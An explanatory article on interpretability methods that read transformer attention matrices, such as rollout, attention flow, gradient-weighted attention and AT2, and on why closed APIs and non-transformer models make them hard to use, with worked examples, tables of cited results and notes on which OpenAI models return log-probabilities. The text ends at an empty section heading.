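# Interpreting Language Models Without Their Attention Matrices: Closed Models and Non-Transformer Models

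## Attention matrices and the methods that read them

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained model produces the outputs it does. Many interpretability methods for language models start from the attention matrix, a table of weights showing how much each piece of a text draws on the others while the model processes it. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models, compute many such tables for every text. Researchers read them to trace a generated sentence back to the passage it came from, look for biases, or find out which parts of a model handle which parts of grammar.

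Some of these methods need only the attention matrices. Others also need gradients or thousands of extra runs of the model. These requirements determine which methods still work when a developer keeps a model's internals private, and which still work on non-transformer models without attention matrices.

### From text to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

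Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a learned representation of the token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

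The attention step runs several heads in parallel, each with its own attention matrix. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation model with stacks of six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads in each attention step. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

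A log-probability is the logarithm of such a probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between log-probabilities equal the gaps between logits. Log-probabilities are also convenient for longer outputs, because adding the tokens' log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole sentence and avoids multiplying many small numbers.

### What a row of the matrix means

For each head, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. Stacking the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of a matrix K gives the attention matrix for that head and that input:

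A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)

The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with another's key. These dot products tend to be large when dₖ, the number of entries in a query or key vector, is large. A softmax over large numbers responds very little to small changes, which hampers training, so Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √dₖ. The softmax then works on each row separately.

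Row *i* therefore contains the weights that the head uses to update token *i* by mixing the values of the tokens it can attend to. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If the third token of a text has scaled scores of 0.69, 1.95 and 0 for the first three tokens, its row is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so 70% of the mixture comes from the second token's value.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Later tokens then get a weight of exactly 0, so the first token's row is always (1, 0, 0, ...).

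Each row of an attention matrix gives the weight a head places on each source token, but not the information the head moves from it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's choice of source tokens is completely separable from what it reads there and what it writes at the destination. A weight of 0.7 on a token whose value vector is close to zero moves almost nothing. This is one reason researchers still dispute how far attention weights explain a model's outputs.

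### Attribution and ablation

Most of the methods below aim at attribution, which means scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. The usual test of contribution is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and seeing what changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a passage as influencing an answer if removing the passage makes the answer less probable.

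One way to evaluate a set of scores is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and record how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If deleting one sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, the log-probability drops by about 2.3. Another way is to delete random subsets of the input and check whether the scores predict the order of the resulting probabilities.

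Researchers also ablate parts of the model itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes head ablation, in which the experimenter sets one head's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures the loss in performance. Testing every head takes one evaluation per head, or 144 for the transformer BERT. The experimenter must also be able to change the model's computation while it runs, not just read it.

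Ablating the input tests what mattered in a text more directly than reading attention weights does, but it requires a new run of the model for every deletion in every text. Attention-based attribution is appealing largely because the original run already produces the attention matrix, so no extra runs are needed. But it can replace ablation only if the weights predict what the ablations would have found.

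### Viewing a single head

The oldest method is to look at one head's matrix for one text. Early studies of BERT found heads that link a verb to its direct object ("baked" to "cake") or a pronoun to the person it refers to ("her" to "lawyer"), as Kadem and Zheng recount.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. While the model generated a sentence listing his three field goals, head 4 of layer 19 put high weight on their distances in the report, "27", "21" and "25". Head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 put their weight on text that seems unrelated to the question, so anyone who looked only at those two heads would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Viewing attention requires only the matrix for each head inspected, but it doesn't show which heads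 to trust.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention weights are also harder to interpret in the upper layers, where each token's vector already contains information from other tokens. A weight on token 3 in layer 20 is a weight on that mixture rather than on the original token alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input.

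Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrices over the heads, then averages the result with the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere). The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each token's earlier content forward. Rollout then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, with each later layer on the left.

A text of three tokens and a model of two layers are enough to show the arithmetic. Each triple below is one token's row.

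| Token | Layer 1 attention | Averaged with identity | Layer 2 attention | Averaged with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.7, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.35, 0.55) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |

The third token's averaged row in layer 2 gives the proportions in which to mix the three averaged rows of layer 1:

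0.05 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.05 × (0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.9 × (0.1, 0.35, 0.55) = (0.155, 0.35, 0.495)

The last layer alone gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which weights the first two tokens equally and makes the third token seem to depend almost entirely on itself. Rollout gives the second token more than twice the weight of the first, because layer 1 had already mixed much of the second token into the third token's vector, and the 0.8 in layer 2 applies to that mixture.

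Attention flow treats the same averaged matrices as a network of pipes, with each weight as the capacity of one pipe, and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the token of interest. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, 0.05 can flow from the first input token through position 1 of the middle layer, 0.05 through position 2 and 0.1 through position 3, for a total of 0.2. The maximum flows from the three input tokens are (0.2, 0.4, 0.55). They add up to more than 1 because attention flow computes each token's maximum separately.

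*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players, and that raw attention weights cannot be. Flow takes more computing time than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the square of the text's length for rollout and with its fourth power for flow, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation for rollout and ten thousand times as much for flow.

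Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking from attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69, so rollout and flow correct the drop in the upper layers but barely improve on raw attention's best single layer. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with gradients instead, all three methods had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 in the last layer, which is close to zero.

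Their test model had no causal mask, and they warned that in models with one, both methods favour the start of the text. In the small example, this happens because the first token's row is always (1, 0, 0), so weight that reaches that token stays there. The second token's weight on the first is 0.3 after layer 1 and 0.475 after layer 2, and with enough similar layers every row would drift towards (1, 0, 0). Abnar and Zuidema recommend first correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

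Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied the drift in general. The rows of every rollout matrix sum to 1, and when the matrix mixes strongly enough, they become nearly identical, so the scores hardly depend on which token one asks about. In transformers they trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, this convergence strengthened with depth. They note that rollout ignores the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks, and they use it to diagnose how attention spreads information, without claiming that it identifies the causes of an output.

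### Attention weighted by gradients

Rollout scores also depend only on the input, so they are the same whether the question is why a model answered "Paris" or why it gave some probability to "London". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) made this objection in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and added that rollout does not separate weights that raised an output's score from weights that lowered it.

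The remedy is the gradient, the rate at which an output score would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Software computes gradients in a backward pass, from the model's output towards its input. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues multiplies the gradients by relevance scores, which it computes by passing the output's score back through every operation in the network. It therefore needs activations and learned parameters from the whole network.

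A simpler version followed. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, put the attention weights themselves in the place of the relevance scores. The steps are these:

1. Choose the output to explain and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to 0, and average over the heads of the layer. The result is one matrix Ā per layer.
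3. Start with the identity matrix as the relevance table R. At each layer, from the bottom up, replace R with R + ĀR.
4. Read off the row of R that belongs to the token from which the model makes its prediction.

Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.7 with a gradient of −0.2, and another gives it a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2. Plain averaging gives the token a score of 0.4, nearly all of it from the first head, even though that head's negative gradient means that increasing its weight would lower the output. Gradient-weighted averaging multiplies each weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. This leaves 0 and 0.2, so the token's score is 0.1.

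Chefer and colleagues worked with image models and image-text models, where the score to explain belongs to a class such as "dog". In a text generator, the natural counterpart is the logit of one particular next token. Grad-SAM, a variant that Eggen and colleagues build on, averages the same products over all layers, whereas Chefer and colleagues accumulate them layer by layer. Both methods need the attention matrices from every layer and the gradient for each attention weight. Saved copies of the matrices are not enough, because computing the gradients requires a backward pass.

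### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, handles unreliable heads by learning one coefficient per head from data, which may be large, small or negative. To score a source, whether a token or a sentence, AT2 multiplies each head's attention from the generated tokens to that source by the head's coefficient, then sums the results over all heads.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ablation to fit the coefficients. For each of 2,000 examples, they made 32 random ablations, removing each token with a probability of one half, and recorded the probability of the original output each time. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new text afterwards requires only its attention weights.

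In tests on Phi-3.5-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 performed about as well as a method that runs many fresh ablations for every text, and better than both a gradient method and a plain average over heads. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task at hand, which suggests that a head's usefulness depends more on the model than on the subject of the text. However, the evidence comes from small open models, and getting coefficients for another model requires running the ablations on it.

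AT2 can use attention weights even when the model doesn't store them. Efficient implementations such as FlashAttention never store the whole matrix, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed the weights they needed from the model's hidden states, the vectors between layers. This took less than half the time of one ordinary run.

### What each method must read

| Method | Required access |
|---|---|
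| Viewing a single head | That head's attention matrix |
| Attention rollout | Attention matrices of all heads in every layer |
| Attention flow | The same as rollout, with far more computing |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021 version) | All attention matrices, plus the gradient of the chosen output for each weight |
| Gradient-weighted relevance (2020 version) | Gradients, activations and learned parameters throughout the model |
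| Learned weighting of heads (AT2) | Once per model: attention matrices, about 64,000 runs with ablations, and the probability of the output in each. For each new text: attention matrices only |

Every row of the table includes attention matrices or something from which to compute them. The more recent *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces a model's statements back to the images, recordings or passages behind them, also needs attention weights and does not apply to models that users can reach only through an API.

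### Matrices withheld and matrices that do not exist

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its provider's product or API. If it is a transformer, the provider computes attention for every request, but the user receives only text and sometimes a few log-probabilities. The provider could return the matrices, run the backward pass, or let a researcher extract the matrices and run the backward pass on its premises. Even if its software discards the attention weights, the provider can recompute them from the hidden states and parameters it holds. Outsiders can't use these methods because the provider has decided not to give them the access they need, and a contract or rule could change that.

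A recurrent model has no attention matrix, even for researchers who can download all of its parameters and record every number it computes. It processes a text one token at a time and computes each new state, which has a fixed size, from the old state and the current token. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this bottleneck, which must compress the whole history into one vector, with attention's direct access to every position. Because the model never assigns a weight to each earlier token, there is no row to view and no attention weight for which to take a gradient. Researchers can derive a token-by-token matrix from the equations of some recurrent models afterwards, but the model never uses that matrix.

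A model can be both closed and non-transformer. If the provider does not disclose the architecture, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has attention matrices.

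## What attention weights show when they can be read

Each entry in an attention matrix is the exact weight a head gave to one source token, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a large weight means that the token caused the output.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Later computation uses the weighted sum of value vectors that a head produces. Suppose one head feeds directly into an output score, and three tokens would add 0, 0.5 and −4 to that score if each had a weight of 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they contribute 0, 0.15 and −0.4, so the score is −0.25. The token with the largest weight has no effect on the score, which is negative because of the token with the smallest weight.

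The first token may contribute nothing because its value vector is close to zero, or because later layers discard what the vector contains. Researchers can correct for the vector's size by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head moves. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits this kind of correction to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020). *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for the vector's direction. Its tests removed growing shares of the tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. This measure identified important tokens better than raw or length-corrected attention at every removal rate, on every model and dataset tested.

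Attention also tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often including the first token of the text, whatever it is. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) had to put attention weights on a logarithmic scale before training another model on them, because a few tokens receive most of the weight in any given head.

A token that contributes nothing itself can still affect the output by taking weight away from other tokens. Masking the first token in the example makes the softmax divide its 0.6 weight between the other two, which raises their weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers the score from −0.25 to −0.625. The token would therefore look important in an ablation, even though the head moved no information from it. So even a weight corrected for the value vector can differ from the result of an ablation.

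### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported the experiments that started the argument over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models tested were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. None were transformers. The attention layer produces one row of weights per text and uses it to average the hidden states into one vector, from which the model makes its prediction. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses the same tests.

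Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. One measure was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction after deleting a single word. They ranked words by attention and by leave-one-out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their classification, question-answering and inference tasks.

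Agreement with gradients was also weak, at 0.08 to 0.47, but it rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on the state at one word is not a weight on that word. The upper layers of a transformer have the same problem.

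They also expected different weights to produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. One model gave a film review a score of 0.01, clearly negative, and put much of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the score at 0.01, and random shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Such alternatives were common, except for patients the model identified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records are decisive.

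Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average IMDB film review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. This does not show that a trained model would produce any of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

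They proposed four tests, again on LSTMs:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight every position equally. On two news datasets the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets: a model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway. On a sentiment dataset, SST, the weights barely changed, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
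- **Guiding a simpler model.** They fixed the weights in a small network that processes each word without its context, and checked whether they helped it.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible.

The adversaries succeeded. On all four remaining datasets they matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. But in most cases their weights were poor guides for the simpler model, as its F1 scores show:

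| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show which words the LSTM relied on, as Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match how the model reached its output, and warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

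### What attention leaves out of a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, used algebra instead of comparing scores. They studied a sentiment classifier with a single layer of softmax attention, which was simple enough for them to write down what each explanation method computes. One method, LIME, removes random sets of words, records the model's predictions and fits a linear formula to them. Each word's score is its coefficient in the formula.

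For a model with one head and a long text of distinct words, the LIME score of the word at position *t* is approximately

1.5 × W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

Here αₜ is the word's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector and W is the model's last layer, which turns a vector into a score. The terms α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value vector of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. The attention weight appears in the formula, so attention and LIME should correlate somewhat. But if W maps the word's value vector to zero, even a large weight on the word has no effect on the score. The formula can also give a negative score when a word counts against the prediction, which attention weights cannot show.

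Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the difference between attention weights and other explanations with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Averaging the weights over the heads makes "popular" the most important word. LIME and the gradient methods do not rank it first, and only LIME and one gradient method mark "questionable" as negative. The formula covers a model without residual connections or feed-forward networks, so it does not apply to a large language model. However, more layers bring more operations that attention weights leave out.

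### Passing relevance through the softmax

Leave-one-out takes one run per token, so researchers look for a method that gives similar scores with a single backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each operation, layer by layer, until every token has a share. Versions of LRP differ in how they divide the score at an attention step. AttnLRP gives half to the weights and half to the values, and passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed numbers and gives the whole score to the values.

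*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on BERT. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with leave-one-out. The last two columns measure how well each method separates important from unimportant tokens when the experimenter deletes them in order (higher is better).

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
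|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST's short sentences but made almost no difference on IMDB's longer reviews. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts convey more overlapping information. Leave-one-out did worse than both LRP methods in the deletion test, so it is an imperfect standard too. Rollout, which uses only attention matrices, had the lowest scores of the four methods in every column.

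They also found that the scores from AttnLRP's equal split depend on the order of multiplication. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 × 3 first gives the 4 a score of 12 and the other two numbers 6 each. Multiplying 3 × 4 first gives the 2 a score of 12 and the others 6 each. Leave-one-out gives all three numbers the same score, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole 24.

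### What gradient weighting really computes

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, expanded the formula of the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, which is known as GAE. For three layers with gradient-weighted matrices Ā₁, Ā₂ and Ā₃, the result is

(Ā₃ + I)(Ā₂ + I)(Ā₁ + I) = I + (Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃) + (Ā₃Ā₂ + Ā₃Ā₁ + Ā₂Ā₁) + Ā₃Ā₂Ā₁

Rollout can multiply attention matrices because their entries are proportions. After gradient weighting, each entry is an estimated contribution to the output, in the output's own units. If a model predicts a length in metres, the entries of each weighted matrix are in metres. Multiplying two of these matrices gives entries in square metres, and adding that product to the original matrices has no clear meaning.

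GAE still gives reasonable results because the entries are usually tiny. Cui and Fan measured an average of 0.00002 over 5,000 images in the image classifier ViT-Base, so the products of the matrices are negligible. Deleting image patches by GAE's ranking gave nearly the same results as using the sum of the single matrices. In practice, GAE adds up contributions layer by layer, much as Grad-SAM does, and barely traces paths between layers.

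In a toy model, Cui and Fan made the products dominate by multiplying the inputs by 10,000. They did not show this in a trained model, and they tested image and image-text models but no text generators. Their criticism undermines the usual explanation of why GAE works more than it undermines GAE's rankings.

### What attention weights can predict

Better ways of combining the weights, such as AT2's learned coefficients, can recover more information. *RIFT* (2026) treats the attention weights of all layers, together with the residual stream, as a network of electrical conductors and scores each token by its path of least resistance to the answer. On 576 prompts from four models, these scores predicted the effect of replacing tokens better than rollout and attention flow did. Their rank correlations were 0.23 to 0.88 higher than those of the comparison methods.

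Attention patterns also carry some information about whether an answer is right. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model, AP-MAE, on attention matrices from StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They used it to sort each head's patterns into clusters, then trained a classifier to predict from the clusters alone whether the code model had completed a piece of Java code correctly. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the completions were correct. It did best when the code model's task was to predict the end of a line.

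Katzy and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. At line endings, removing a few heads from the 15-billion-parameter model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions in a sample of 2,000, or 13.6%. Removing too many heads made every correct prediction wrong. Some gains came from removing heads whose patterns the classifier associated with errors, and others from removing heads whose patterns it associated with correct answers. A head's pattern can therefore help predict success even when the model does better without the head. Katzy and colleagues suggest that competing circuits inside the model interfere with each other, but did not test this.

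### Where a head reads and what caused the output

Recent experiments still find large differences between the positions that receive the most attention and those that most affect the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer that processes sequences from number theory, with one position for each whole number. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. The paper then uses activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although the attention head listed in the paper gave it a weight below 0.01. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten.

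*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction, averaged over all heads, was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. This average did not distinguish failure from success, though it could hide a single decisive head.

An attention matrix shows where a head reads, for example that head 4 of layer 19 put most of its weight on certain positions while the model was writing a given word. In upper layers, the head is reading the vectors at those positions rather than the original tokens. Showing that a passage caused an answer requires changing or removing the passage, and showing that a head caused it requires changing the head's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B*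 (2026) patches each head and multiplies the effect by the head's length-corrected attention.

Kadem and Zheng point out that even an intervention can mislead if two heads do the same job, since removing either one alone may change little. Even so, users of a closed model lose more by being unable to intervene on its heads than by being unable to see its attention weights. They can still test whether a passage mattered by changing the text and running the model again.

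## What a closed model's interface lets through

An application built on a closed model sends text and settings to the provider's server, which returns little of what it computes.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose an application sends a hosted transformer a 100,000-token contract and asks which clause deals with late payment. The server splits the text into tokens, adds markers that separate the instructions from the user's message, and runs the prompt through the model. The server keeps every head's keys and values, because they are used to compute every later token, and discards the attention weights and hidden states once the next step has used them.

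After picking the first token of the answer, the server runs the model again on that token alone. Each head adds one row to its attention matrix by comparing the new token's query with the stored keys.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI estimates in its guide to reasoning models that this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills these tokens as output but does not show them. The API returns the number of reasoning tokens and, if the application asks OpenAI not to store the response, an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The application can send this copy back with its next request but cannot read it.

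| Value | What the server does with it | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Computes them in blocks and discards them | Nothing |
| Hidden states | Discards them after use | Nothing |
| Keys and values | Keeps them until the answer is complete, sometimes longer | Nothing |
| Logits | Uses them to pick each token, then discards them | At most 20 log-probabilities per token, from some models |
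| Reasoning tokens | Keeps them in the model's context | Their number, sometimes a summary or an encrypted copy |
| Answer | Sends it | The full text |

Providers keep keys and values longer when they expect another request that starts with the same text, because reusing them avoids processing the text again. OpenAI introduced a 12-hour option for this caching in October (*Changelog*, 2026).

### Why the server has no matrix to send

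A simple program would compute attention in three passes, writing out all the scores, applying the softmax to each row, and multiplying the result by the values. The complete matrix would be in memory before the last pass. Serving software instead uses fused attention kernels, which are programs for graphics processors that combine the three operations and work through the matrix one block at a time. FlashAttention is a widely used example.

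A row with scaled scores of 0.69, 1.95 and 0 has the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose the three tokens' values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the kernel handles two tokens per block:

1. For tokens 1 and 2, it adds up the exponentials of the scores, 2 + 7 = 9, and the exponentials times the values, 2 × 10 + 7 × 20 = 160.
2. For token 3, it adds 1 to the first total and 1 × 30 to the second, which gives 10 and 190.
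3. It divides 190 by 10 and gets 19.

The full weights give the same result, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 19. But the kernel kept only two running totals for the row and divided at the end, so it never computed the weight 0.2. Real kernels also subtract the largest score from every score so that the exponentials do not overflow.

The saving is very large for long texts. A hypothetical model with 60 layers of 32 heads has 1,920 heads. Under a causal mask, row *i* of a head's attention matrix has *i* weights that can differ from zero, so for the 100,000-token contract each matrix has 100,000 × 100,001 / 2, or about 5 billion, such weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about 10 GB per head, or about 19 TB for the whole model.

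The keys and values take up far less space than the attention matrices. If each token has 8,192 numbers for its keys and as many for its values in every layer, they take up about 200 GB, and many models reduce this by sharing keys and values among heads. Doubling the length of the text doubles the space for keys and values but quadruples the space for attention matrices.

Memory explains why serving software discards the attention matrices, but a provider could still offer useful attribution scores without sending all 19 TB. To trace an answer of 500 tokens, a method like AT2 needs only the rows for those tokens, about 192 GB for the contract. The server could compute these rows block by block, multiply each head's weights by that head's coefficient, and keep a running sum. If it also summed the scores of the tokens in each sentence, it would return only 4,000 scores for a contract of 4,000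 sentences. A reasoning model would complicate this, because its answer may depend on the contract through hidden reasoning tokens, and the method would then need their rows too.

### What the APIs return

OpenAI has two main interfaces for generating text, Chat Completions and Responses. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists the settings that a Chat Completions request can contain, and none of them returns attention weights, hidden states or gradients. The closest thing to an internal value is the log-probability. On models that support it, an application can get the log-probability of every output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

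The API returns log-probabilities only for text the model has just written. This limits ablation, which usually measures how much less probable the original answer becomes after part of the input is deleted. With an open-weight model, a researcher can feed in the original answer and read off the probability of each token. With Chat Completions, the model writes a new answer to the shortened text, and once that answer differs from the original, the log-probabilities no longer apply to the original. Even at the first token that differs, the original token may not be among the 20 that the API lists.

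Whether an application gets log-probabilities depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support them, according to the changelog. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept `none`, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

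OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). According to OpenAI, they also reject requests that set the effort to `none`. If the rule for GPT-6 still applies, they return no log-probabilities, but OpenAI has not stated this about GPT-6.2.

Users give conflicting reports on whether GPT-5 models return log-probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lost the log-probabilities they had relied on from GPT-4o when they moved to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that OpenAI had not offered them for any reasoning model since o1-preview, its first. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The requests they quoted in full had reasoning switched off.

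Both accounts can be right, since they concern different models and settings. The later models were also unreliable at returning alternative tokens. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 listed up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. These are only a few people's tests, and the errors look more like bugs than deliberate restrictions.

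| OpenAI models | Log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Yes | Users' reports |
| GPT-5 mini | No | Users' reports |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes with reasoning off, but with errors when users asked for alternatives | Users' tests |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Official guide |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Official changelog |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Follows from the official guide |
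| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably no | Inferred from the rule for GPT-6 |

So the most capable models return the least information. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't let users set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. To estimate how probable an answer was, a user has to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer appears.

Applications can request a summary of the hidden reasoning, and for some models they can choose between a concise and a detailed one. These requests can also fail. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, OpenAI forum user JD42 reported that the concise setting had begun to return nothing.

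In 2025, Google's own interface for Gemini could return log-probabilities for some models. Google also runs a second interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but it did not yet support log-probabilities, according to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, where Jiri_Podivin had asked why his request failed. Anthropic's interface had no log-probability setting in 2025, and for its Claude 4 models it returned a summary of the reasoning. Neither company's interface returned attention matrices.

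### Whether there is a matrix to withhold

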